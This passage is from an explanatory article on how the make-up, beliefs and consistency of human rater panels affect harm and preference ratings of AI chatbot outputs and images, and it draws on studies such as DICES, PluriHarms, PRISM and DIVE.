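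All the comments were in English, and all the raters reported reading and writing it well, which excludes most of the population in many countries. Raters could answer that they did not understand a comment, and those in North America, Western Europe and Oceania did so about 6% of the time, compared with 2% to 4% elsewhere. People in the other regions may have been more reluctant to admit confusion, or the raters recruited there may have been unusually educated. Either would distort a comparison between countries.

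### Recent studies of chatbots and images

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. This figure comes from a model for ordered ratings, so it most likely describes the odds of a higher rating, not the average score. Age, politics and ethnicity had no significant effect on toxicity ratings but did affect other judgements. Black raters found the responses more emotionally aware than White raters did, and conservatives found them more emotionally aware than liberals did. The main results table does not include country, so the study adds little about how Americans and Germans differ.

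Unlike Pei and Jurgens, Ali and colleagues included a term for each participant, which makes their significance tests more trustworthy. But their prompts were all about gender, which may be why gender mattered and ethnicity did not. They also used a chatbot without safety training, so the responses were cruder than those of most commercial products.

Rastogi and colleagues recruited nearly equal numbers of raters from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity for their image study. Its dataset, DIVE, appears to use the same 637 people as the image study by Wang and colleagues, so the two are not independent evidence. A woman's harm rating was higher than a man's with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black compared with White raters and 0.503 for the youngest compared with the oldest group. When raters were asked how harmful other people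 would find the image, the probabilities fell to 0.52 for gender and 0.53 for ethnicity.

The gaps on some images are larger than these averages. Rastogi and colleagues simulated a panel of five raters from one group and a panel of five from everyone else 100 times. They counted the images that the group's panel flagged as unsafe and the other panel passed in at least half of the repetitions. Among 450 images chosen for possible bias or stereotypes, South Asian, Latino and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 that the other panels passed, or about 6%. The set favoured images on which earlier raters had disagreed, so the share would probably be lower among ordinary images.

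People can see either more or less harm than outsiders do in material about their own group. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings from raters who belonged to the group that a text targeted with ratings from those who did not. Outsiders gave lower ratings than group members to texts about Asian people, but higher ratings to texts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. A panel without any members of the targeted group can therefore overstate harm as well as miss it.

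### Which differences recur

The table compares the overall differences in four datasets.

| Material | Women and men | Black and White raters | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations (DICES) | Women probably higher | No clear difference | Younger higher |
| Reddit comments (POPQUORN) | No difference | Black raters higher | Over-60s higher |
| AI-generated images (DIVE) | Women higher | Black raters higher | Almost no difference |
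| Chatbot responses about gender | Women higher | No difference on toxicity | No difference on toxicity |

Women saw somewhat more harm than men in two of the four datasets and probably in a third, and they didn't see less overall in any of them. Black raters gave higher ratings than White raters in two datasets, and White raters didn't give higher ratings in any. Younger people were stricter about chatbot conversations but older people were stricter about Reddit comments, so a researcher can't take an age correction from one study and apply it to another.

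South Asian raters saw more harm than White raters in both DICES and DIVE, but East Asian raters saw less harm than White raters in DICES and more in DIVE. This may be because the groups were defined differently. DIVE's East Asian group included people from the Middle East, and its South Asian group included people from Southeast Asia, whereas Homan and colleagues counted Middle Eastern raters under "Other" in their analysis of DICES.

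Raters' traits can also be correlated within a panel. Among the 100 raters in *PluriHarms*, conservatives considered religion more important (a correlation of 0.45 in size), and women tended to be more liberal (0.22). Ten traits give 45 pairs to test, so a few of the weaker correlations could be due to chance. Where the correlations are real, political differences may partly explain why men and women rate harm differently, and adding women to a panel would also change its political makeup.

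## How much does background explain, and does a balanced panel help?

One objection to studies of group differences is that people differ more within groups than between them. In the DICES conversation about the lynching tree, 16 of 23 Black raters and 9 of 25 White raters answered "unsafe". Guessing each rater's answer from race alone would be wrong for 16 of the 48 people, compared with 23 if the guess were "unsafe" for everyone. But this conversation was picked to illustrate a wide gap, and knowing a rater's race would help much less on most items.

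### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy, which the sociologist William Robinson described in 1950, is the assumption that an individual thinks what their group thinks on average. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested how much group membership helps predict individual ratings. The researchers took 111,780 ratings by 5,002 people from the Stanford toxic comments dataset and trained three versions of a model to predict whether a particular person would call a comment toxic.

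The basic version had a separate component for each rater, trained on that person's ratings. The second added a component shared by everyone in the same group, such as all women. The third was the same as the second, except that the researchers randomly shuffled people among the groups. The table shows some of the scores on comments that were not in the raters' training data. The scores run from 0 to 100 and give toxic and non-toxic labels equal weight.

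| Raters | Own ratings only | Real groups added | Shuffled groups added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Non-binary people | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |

Grouping raters by their real gender, age, education or sexual orientation brought no significant improvement, and shuffled groups did just as well. Without this shuffled control, the one-point gain for the youngest raters could have looked like an effect of age, when it probably came from the model being larger.

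But the basic version already had about 17 of each person's own ratings to learn from. The experiment shows that background adds little once a person's rating habits are known, but researchers recruiting a new panel know nothing about its members' habits. Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group membership can still be a useful starting guess. They also expect it to matter more for comments that attack a particular group than for toxicity in general.

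Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, found similar variety within groups when they compared GPT-4's safety ratings with those of 112 DICES raters. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the average of all the raters, compared with 0.51 for the median rater. Individual raters' correlations with GPT-4 had a standard deviation of 0.107. If race and gender explained those differences, the spread would be smaller among people of the same race and gender. In the ten groups it ranged from 0.075 among Latina women to 0.132 among Asian men, so some groups varied more than the whole panel.

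The data could not show whether GPT-4 agreed better with some groups than others. Random sets of raters, each as large as the group of Latina women, would have produced correlations with GPT-4 from 0.44 to 0.64. With a range that wide, a real disadvantage of several hundredths could easily go unnoticed.

### Who rates, and what they rate

Two studies from 2026 compare the raters' traits with the features of the texts they judged. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed four datasets of offensive or hateful language, including POPQUORN, D3CODE and the Stanford comments. They fitted multilevel models, as Homan and colleagues had for DICES, but with hundreds of possible effects, such as a rater's age, the number of slurs in a comment, and combinations of the two. The method pushed weak effects toward zero, and the researchers counted an effect only if its 90% interval excluded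 zero.

Across POPQUORN and the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, 22 effects survived, and none was a rater trait on its own. Sixteen were features of the text, one combined age with political ideology, and five combined a text feature with a rater trait. In POPQUORN, for example, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's.

In the Stanford comments, the only rater traits that remained linked to the ratings in all three subsets analysed were whether the rater was fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought it should be removed. These hardly count as background, since they are nearly the same judgement as the rating itself.

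For D3CODE, the researchers split the 4,309 raters into two random halves and analysed each half. Only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both. The only trait that survived on its own in both halves was a moral attitude, how much a person values protecting others from harm. Xu and Jurgens also cite evidence that moral values affect judgements of offensiveness more than geography or culture does. If about half the effects don't replicate across two samples of more than 2,000 people each, a panel of 100 is unlikely to identify them reliably.

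"No surviving effect" does not mean that the groups were equal, as Maurer and colleagues' reanalysis of POPQUORN shows. Pei and Jurgens had used a regression with no term for individual raters and reported that Black raters scored comments 0.29 points higher than White raters. When Maurer and colleagues added that term, every significant group difference lost its significance. The estimated gap between Black and White raters was still 0.29 points, but the standard errors had grown about three and a half times.

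That increase also gives a rough estimate of how much individual raters differ. With about 50 ratings per person, Kish's correction implies that around a quarter of the variation among ratings of the same comment comes from lasting differences between people that their gender, race, age and education don't explain.

*PluriHarms* directly measures how much raters' traits explain their ratings. Its 100 raters scored prompts for harm from 0 to 100 and answered questions about their background, moral values, empathy and knowledge of AI. The researchers then calculated R², the share of the variation in ratings that a statistical model accounts for.

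| Predictors | R² |
|---|---|
| Rater traits | 0.023 |
| Rater traits and their combinations | 0.069 |
| Prompt features | 0.273 |
| Prompt features and rater traits | 0.307 |

Raters who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher ratings, while men and more educated or more liberal people gave lower ones. The researchers point out that traits could not have explained much of the variation in ratings, because most of it came from the prompts, which they had chosen to range from harmless to clearly harmful. Traits would have explained a larger share if the prompts had all been equally harmful.

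On the other hand, the R² of 0.023 may be too high. With 100 people, 13 traits that had nothing to do with harm would explain about 13% of the variation between raters' average scores by chance. If differences between those averages made up a fifth of all the variation in scores, that would give an R² of 0.026. The models of rater traits also had no term for individual raters, so their significance tests have the same weakness as the original POPQUORN analysis.

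GPT-4.1 predicted a person's ratings more accurately from 100 of their past ratings than from the panel's average ratings. Its predictions for other prompts were wrong by about 20 points on average when it received the person's own ratings, compared with 25 when it received the panel's averages.

### How a weak predictor can still bias a panel

A trait that barely predicts an individual's rating can still shift a panel's result. Suppose half the target population owns a dog, and people rate the antihistamine response for harm from 0 to 100. Dog owners rate it 54 on average and everyone else rates it 46, with a standard deviation of 25 within each group.

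The population average is 50, and each group's average is four points from it. The variance between groups is therefore 4² = 16 and the variance within them is 25² = 625, so dog ownership explains 16/641 = 2.5% of the variation, about as much as the traits in *PluriHarms*. Knowing whether someone owns a dog reduces the typical error in guessing their rating from 25.3 points to 25.0. A randomly chosen dog owner gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen non-owner only 59% of the time.

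But a panel of only dog owners will average 54, however large it is. The table combines this four-point bias with the random error, as in the earlier example of an unbalanced panel.

| Raters | All dog owners: typical error | Half dog owners: typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.1 points | 12.5 points |
| 40 | 5.6 points | 4.0 points |
| 400 | 4.2 points | 1.3 points |

Balancing a panel of four barely helps, because the result depends mostly on which four people take part. Balancing a panel of 400 removes about 70% of the error. Above about 39 raters, the bias is larger than the random error.

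That threshold applies to a single item. Suppose the study instead averages ratings over hundreds of prompts about animals, and dog owners are eight points stricter on all of them. Each rater's reactions to particular prompts then largely cancel out, leaving only their general strictness. If this makes up a quarter of the individual variance, as in POPQUORN, the bias exceeds the random error once the panel has about ten raters. A laboratory should therefore worry first about panel size if it uses three raters, and about where the raters come from if it uses 30.

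### Quotas and reweighting

The most direct way to balance a panel is to set quotas for how many people to recruit from each group. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used quotas to recruit 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk to 21 language models and rate the responses. For the United Kingdom and the United States, they used samples matched to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate national studies, so that countries with many online workers would not dominate.

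Quotas can balance a panel only on the traits researchers choose to measure, and only among the people they can reach. The two "representative" samples still differed somewhat from recent census figures, and the whole panel was disproportionately White, Western and educated. Everyone spoke English and was recruited through the same site, Prolific.

Researchers can also correct the balance afterwards by reweighting, which pollsters call post-stratification. Each rater gets a weight of t/s, where t is their group's share of the target population and s is its share of the panel. In the earlier example, the population was half White and half Black, but the panel was 80% White. White raters would get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and Black raters 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. With the percentages from the lynching conversation, these weights remove the ten-point bias, but they increase the random error because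 each rating from the smaller group has more influence.

| Raters | Unweighted: typical error | Reweighted: typical error | Balanced by quota: typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 points | 18 points | 15 points |
| 100 | 11 points | 6 points | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 10 points | 2 points | 1.5 points |

With ten raters, reweighting gains nothing, because two Black raters' ratings then make up half the result. Quotas do better at every panel size, so reweighting is mainly useful when it is too late to recruit again. It also can't help a group with no raters.

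Two studies suggest that a language model cannot reliably stand in for a group missing from the panel. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) gave models profiles such as "Black woman" before they rated texts. The profiles moved all of a model's ratings up or down, but the direction was not reliably related to the group's views. On offensiveness, the more a profile raised the ratings, the worse they matched the group's (a correlation of −0.93). Movva and colleagues found that GPT-4 could not predict which DICES conversations Black, Asian or Latino raters would find more unsafe than White raters did.

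### Panels for affected groups

Some items are better judged by particular groups than by a cross-section of the public. Maurer and colleagues suggest spending the budget unevenly, for instance by having many women of different backgrounds judge comments containing slurs against women, and using fewer raters for comments that nobody disputes. In one half of the D3CODE raters, women reacted more strongly than men to words associated with prostitution. A general panel that is half women would dilute that reaction.

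If women judge the sexist comments and a general panel judges the rest, the overall harmfulness rate mixes the opinions of two populations. The researchers should report the two sets of items separately, or have the general panel judge the sexist comments too.

A specialist panel also has to be large enough to show the range of opinion in its group. Suppose a study draws one White and one Black rater at random from people who react to the lynching conversation as the DICES raters did. The chance that only the Black rater says "unsafe" is 0.64 × 0.70, or 45%. The chance that both give the same answer is 44%, and the chance that only the White rater says "unsafe" is 11%. A reader who treated each rater as representative of their group would therefore see no gap, or a gap in the wrong direction, 55% of the time, although the true gap is 34 points.

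Detecting smaller gaps takes far more raters. To have a 90% chance of detecting the eight-point difference between dog owners and others on a single item, a study needs 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² × 25²/8², or about 205 raters in each group. A panel of 30 with one person from each combination of two genders, three age groups and five ethnicities is a sensible way to estimate an overall average, but it can't show what people in any one of those 30 groups think.

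Results reported by group also need enough ratings in each group. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which had marketing professionals compare models' ideas, found much the same rankings across the large age groups between 25 and 64. The rankings appeared to shift at 18 to 24 and 65 to 74, but those groups supplied only 192 and 97 evaluations, so the shifts may be chance. In a table without margins of error, these two groups would stand out most, even though their figures are the least reliable.

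### Does the panel change which model wins?

PRISM is the best starting point, although its raters judged which responses they liked, not only which were harmless. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of this is probably noise, because the top ten models came out nearly level when Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people from the whole panel. Topic also mattered, because participants wrote their own prompts and some models did better on controversial subjects than on everyday ones.

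The researchers then simulated what would happen if a panel chose one model for everybody:

1. Draw a panel from the census-matched sample, for example 20 people, or 100 men.
2. Select the model with the highest average rating from that panel.
3. Calculate how well that model suits the whole population and particular groups within it.
4. Repeat with new panels and compare the results.

Panels of 10 or 20 chose a worse model for the population more often than panels of 100 did. In the American sample, panels of 100 men also chose less well than representative panels of 100. Panels of 100 White people chose models that were slightly better for the population on average than those chosen by representative panels, but worse for non-White people. White people were the majority, so their gains could outweigh everyone else's losses, and the overall average alone would make the all-White panel look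 better.

No choice of panel would have satisfied everyone. Even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the four or fewer responses they saw.

In a larger study, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom compare 28 models. They set quotas for 22 groups, weighted the results using census data and reported them by group. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 54. In Britain, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Gemini 2.5 Pro still came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best.

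Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, so part of these shifts is chance. But the groups supplied similar numbers of comparisons, so chance is unlikely to explain why age mattered about twice as much as politics or ethnicity. Participants again chose their own topics, so older people may have preferred different models because they asked different questions. The researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to raters and benefits if companies want larger and more varied panels.

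Their results give less reason to expect the winner to change on safety. Participants called a tie 65% of the time when asked which model did better on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when asked which was better overall. Models seldom have the chance to do something unsafe in ordinary conversations. Only about 350 of every thousand safety comparisons favour either model, which leaves little data for comparing groups.

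In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), raters often disagreed about individual items, yet groups defined by politics, age and gender all ranked the models in nearly the same order as the full panel. Groups that differ only in strictness will rank the models alike, just as Anna and Ben found the same improvement.

### Does it change how a trained model behaves?

A panel's preferences can influence training only if the responses it compares differ in ways that matter to its members. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers four secular answers, even a perfectly balanced panel can't express the preference for a faith-based answer.

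Researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among responses selected to reflect different values, and opinions varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, whose English answers matched only 41% of human preferences. In 60% to 80% of cases, none of a model's four answers expressed traditional values, or none emphasised economic and physical security.

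Asking one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised the share of four-response sets that included a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. Models trained on such sets were also much better at learning to favour a chosen value. But GPT-4o picked the preferred responses and scored the trained models, so the experiment doesn't show how human ratings would have worked.

Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see disagreement on a single prompt. The subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity contain 2,215 people, so balancing the sample after recruitment left out more than a third of the raters.

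Ali and colleagues tested more directly how a panel's make-up affects training. They trained separate copies of seven language models on ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and White or Black participants, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each pair. Models trained on women's ratings did 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings did 5.0 points better than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings did 4.7 points better than those trained on Black participants'.

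These differences are hard to attribute to the groups' values. Each participant rated only five of 1,761 responses, so the two groups in a pair had partly judged different material. Agreement on toxicity was also low within every group, with alphas from 0.33 to 0.44. Two models trained on random halves of the panel would also differ somewhat, and a gap of three to five points means little without knowing by how much. Orlikowski and colleagues included shuffled groups in their experiment to provide this baseline.

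How the researchers processed the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority labels, and a five-point scale reduced it about 22% more than a yes/no scale. Keeping every rating preserves minority opinions, but it also provides more training data (5,475 ratings instead of at most 1,761 majority labels), so the benefit may not come from the minority opinions.

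## What else biases a rater's judgement?

Two raters of the same age, gender and ethnicity can still judge an item differently because they hold different beliefs or one of them is tired. Adding raters averages out such differences only if they vary randomly across the pool.

### Attitudes and beliefs

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, had 641 people in the United States rate 15 short posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were unprejudiced posts in African American English, and five contained swearing that targeted no group. The participants then answered questions about their attitudes to subjects such as free speech and racism.

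Participants' beliefs predicted their ratings much better than their race did. The more strongly people endorsed racist beliefs, the less offensive they found the prejudiced posts (a correlation of −0.51, which accounts for about 26% of the variation between people's average ratings). Black participants rated the same posts only 0.26 points more offensive than White participants did on a five-point scale, which accounts for about 1% of the variation.

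The 26% partly reflects an overlap between the posts and the questions. One post plays down racism against Black people, and the questions measured whether participants deny that racial inequality exists. Someone who agrees with a post is unlikely to call it racist. But a second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, found a link in the same direction.

Conservative participants rated the prejudiced posts as less toxic but the posts in African American English as more toxic. In a dataset with similar numbers of both, these tendencies could cancel out in the overall harmfulness rate even if the panel flagged the wrong posts. Adding raters from the same pool would reproduce its mix of beliefs, and a quota for race would hardly change it. Although Sap and colleagues recruited for political diversity, 59% of their participants were liberal and 29% conservative.

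### Where each rater draws the line

Raters who rank items in the same order can still disagree about where harm begins. In one rating round for *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), two experienced raters found stigma in 30% and 25% of the items, while a rater who had just joined found it in 67%. With a gap this wide, agreement (Gwet's AC1) could have been at most 0.27 with the first rater and 0.17 with the second, even if the newcomer had marked every item they marked. The actual values were 0.08 and 0.11, so the newcomer also disagreed with them about which items were worse.

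When three raters rank items identically, the majority label is the label of the rater with the middle threshold. With these three thresholds, the panel would report stigma in 30% of items. If someone as strict as the newcomer replaced either of the others, it would report stigma in 67%. A larger panel is less sensitive to one replacement, but its result still depends on the typical threshold in the pool.

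*Annotating for Hate Speech* (Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues, 2020) tried to reduce such differences by replacing a yes/no question with several layers of questions, which appeared to raise agreement in a pilot. *PluriHarms* instead gave raters an example for each end of its scale, with a question about the weather at 0 and one about trafficking children at 100, but raters still had to decide where everything in between belonged.

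### The same rater, asked twice

Raters also disagree with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses to their own questions and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called that response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then tested their models only on the strong preferences, which are more consistent but leave out the close calls.

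Some judgements vary less when repeated. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and no repeated score moved by more than one point. Similarity is probably easier to judge than harm or quality.

Random inconsistency in raters' answers matters most in small panels. Xu and Jurgens cited a 25% rate of inconsistent answers. On a yes/no question, that rate would arise if each answer departed from the rater's usual view about 15% of the time, since two answers differ when exactly one of them departs (2 × 0.146 × 0.854 = 0.25). If three raters all normally consider a response harmful, their majority label would then be "harmless" 6% of the time. With 11 such raters, this would happen 0.2% of the time.

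Average ratings from larger panels are very repeatable. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), 30 new people judged 30 of the original items, and their average ratings correlated at 0.98 with the original averages. For another 30 people, who saw slightly different wording, the correlation was 0.97.

Instability can also be systematic. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two raters scored 250 texts a second time for how subjective they were. Their new scores correlated at only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier scores, but at 0.68 with each other's. Both raters had shifted in the same direction, perhaps because they had a clearer idea of the task. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) recommend measuring raters' agreement with themselves as well as with one another. The Estonian result shows why both are useful,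 since the raters' agreement with each other in the second round would alone have made their scores look fairly reliable.

### Answers with no preference behind them

Some raters may change their answers because they have no opinion to report. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random between surveys. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the data used to train chatbots have the same problem. It calls an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind. Other answers change because the rater misread the task or has a real opinion that isn't yet settled.

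To tell these apart, the researchers propose checking whether an answer stays the same after a delay or a change of wording or order, and whether it fits the rater's answers to related items. A rater can pass all these checks and still misunderstand the study, for example by always taking "helpful" to mean "informative".

The researchers first looked at PRISM's chatbot conversations and found 44 cases in which the same person had rated the same response to the same prompt from the same model at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person had scored an ordinary reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

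These 44 cases don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The classification also depended on whether the researchers could imagine a stable preference about the content. All 25 non-attitudes concerned greetings, thanks or factual questions rather than questions of values. A low score for a greeting might still express a preference, since PRISM participants saw up to four responses together and may have liked another one better.

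The evidence on harm comes from *PluriHarms*, in which Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent and looked for raters who scored the two prompts in a pair more than 30 points apart.

| Pair | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Raters more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankers' education | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
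| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

Individual raters were about equally inconsistent on the app prompts and the reactor prompts, but only the app differences averaged out across the panel. The second reactor prompt scored 15 points lower on average than the first, and a larger panel would have reproduced that gap. The gap may not be an error, though, because one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. The first prompt asks how to increase reactivity quickly while ignoring alarms, and the second asks how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. A rater could reasonably think that the second sounds more like an engineer's question.

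### Does removing inconsistent raters help?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority harm label for 18.6% of the *PluriHarms* prompts. Nobody in that dataset rated the same prompt twice, so they measured inconsistency indirectly:

1. Sort the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy.
2. For each rater, calculate how much the scores vary within a theme.
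3. Divide this by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores.
4. Average the results over themes, and split the panel at the median.

The less consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. The researchers conclude that inconsistency biases a panel towards calling things harmless.

This measure has a serious weakness, because people can have good reasons to score prompts on the same theme differently. Suppose one prompt asks for a safe dose of a dog's medicine and another asks how to poison a dog with it. Anna, who objects to any mention of medicines, scores both 90. Ben scores them 10 and 90. The measure counts Ben as less consistent, although he has paid more attention to what each prompt asks. His average is also 40 points lower than Anna's, so raters like these two would produce the reported link between inconsistency and leniency even if no one answered at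 random. The problem is particularly likely in *PluriHarms*, which deliberately varied how harmful its prompts were.

The headline figure of 18.6% also seems to be the sum of two effects. In the paper's appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority label. The label changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Adding the two gives 28 of 150, or 18.7%, but only the first effect would apply to a study that filters its raters. Similarly, if the halves differ by 13 points, removing the lower half raises the panel's average by only about 6.6 points.

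Some labels would change even if researchers removed half the raters at random. If the share of people who call a prompt harmful were spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the prompts, a random half of the panel would give a different majority on about six of them. *PluriHarms* has many borderline prompts, so the number is probably higher. Seventeen still looks like more than chance would produce, but a comparison with random halves would show whether it is.

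The main objection to filtering is that it may remove a minority view. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so their filter probably wouldn't exclude a particular demographic group. It would still remove many of the more lenient raters, whose leniency may be a sincere opinion.

Filtering can also remove people who find an item hard for good reason. One PRISM participant gave scores of 87 and 54, on separate occasions, to a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A thoughtful rater may see such an answer as either balanced or evasive. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such ratings carry some information and suggest giving them less weight. They also say that nobody knows yet whether filtering produces a better reward model.

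A more direct method, which the researchers suggest, is to repeat 5% to 8% of each rater's items, giving 15 to 20 repeats per person, with at least 20 other items between each original and its repeat. For a rater who is 75% consistent, 20 repeats give a standard error of about ten percentage points. That is precise enough to identify someone who clicks at random, but not to rank careful raters. It's safer to remove only the clearest cases of random clicking and to report the result with and without them.

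### Judging something other than harm

Raters can be consistent and still respond to something the study wasn't designed to measure. The image study by Wang and colleagues shows this most directly, because its 637 raters could explain their scores and left 5,372 comments on the images.

Many raters treated poor image quality as harm. They called distorted faces disturbing, and one rater took one as a sign of pain. Others objected when the picture didn't match the prompt. Although the instructions told them to focus on the image, some raters also judged the user's request, much as DICES raters had blamed the chatbot for the user's words. Nudity tended to override other problems, such as stereotypes.

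Raters' moral reactions also mattered. A language model detected moral language in 24% of their comments but 7% of the prompts. Raters who wrote about purity, a moral concern related to disgust, gave harm scores about 0.85 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4. This difference is uncertain because the model had found only 20% of such comments in an earlier test.

The comments may not be typical of the panel either. A third of the raters wrote none, while 90 wrote more than 20 each and so supplied at least 35% of the total. The comments show what kinds of reasons people have, but not how common each one is.

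In text, length, fluency and a confident tone can influence raters in a similar way. A long answer may look careful and a confident one well informed, whatever it recommends. If the chatbot states the dog's dose without hesitation, raters who know nothing about medicines may assume the dose is safe. Length could also make an answer seem more harmful, since a longer answer to a dangerous request may seem to give more help.

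People tend to notice the same surface features. When raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* compared responses, their scores correlated at 0.69 for similarity of form but only 0.45 for similarity of meaning. If a study's raters judge harm partly by form, they may therefore agree more, and adding raters will not remove the error this causes. Researchers can test for this bias by showing some raters a short version of a piece of advice and others a long version.

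### The item, the rater or the question?

When raters disagree, it isn't obvious whether the item is ambiguous, the raters differ or the question is flawed. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tried to separate these causes. They took 720 conversations from Anthropic's training data, each with two possible responses, and recruited 33 computer science students. Two students judged each conversation, rating each response from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, choosing the better one. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

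Agreement was similar for both questions, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for choices. This goes against the common belief that people find it easier to compare two responses than to score one.

But the response a student rated higher often differed from the one they chose directly. The two matched 60% of the time, counting ties. Different students who answered the same question matched 54% to 59% of the time, so changing the question altered the result almost as much as changing the person. By kappa, students agreed somewhat better with themselves (0.50) than with each other (about 0.39).

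Part of the mismatch probably arises because people's answers change over time. The students never answered the same question twice, so the study has no baseline for how often they would have changed their minds anyway. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports 68% consistency after three days, which suggests that such changes could explain a large part of the mismatch.

Raters also tended to disagree on different items when giving ratings than when making choices. About 10% of the ratings and 13% of the choices showed strong disagreement, but only about a quarter of these cases overlapped. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that few items are ambiguous regardless of how researchers ask about them. But the overlap is about twice what chance would produce, and with only two raters per item, one careless answer can easily create a strong disagreement. A study with ten raters per item might find more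 items that are always difficult.

Adding more raters can't correct a mismatch between the question they are asked and what the researchers want to know. If a paper is about how harmful a model's responses are, asking raters to choose between two responses produces the wrong data, because the better response can still be harmful.

### Order, tiredness and repeated exposure

The order of responses can also affect raters' judgements. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students preferred the first response 43% of the time and the second 37%, probably because the first responses were better rather than because they came first. When the students rated responses individually, 23% of the first responses got the top score, compared with 16% of the second. Without these individual ratings, the researchers would have had to reverse the order for half the raters to distinguish the effect of quality from that of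 position.

Raters on small panels may tire because each often has many responses to judge. The 17 raters in the first phase of *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* gave about 2,800 ratings each. Someone who has read hundreds of harmful responses may start to skim, or may find the next one less shocking. Others may become more alert to harm as they learn what to look for.

Whether such changes average out depends on the study's design. Suppose raters steadily become more lenient, calling ten percentage points fewer responses harmful by the end of the study than at the start. If they judge all of an old model's responses first and then all of a new model's, the new model will look five points safer even if the two are equal. Adding more raters would not remove this false improvement. Showing each rater the responses in a different random order would, because the change would then affect both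 models equally.

### Careless and machine-written answers

Some people recruited online to enlarge a small panel will not do the work properly. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* recruited raters through Prolific at $14 an hour and still removed 151 of 972 judgements (16%) because of incomplete responses, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. The DICES team had removed a similar share of its raters.

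Careful raters also make mistakes. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, raters reviewed their own disagreements. They had originally given identical answers between 34% and 82% of the time, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted answers that could both be true as agreement, they agreed at least 72% of the time on every question. Random mistakes average out, but a large panel will underestimate harmfulness by a predictable amount if many of its raters mark everything "harmless" to finish quickly.

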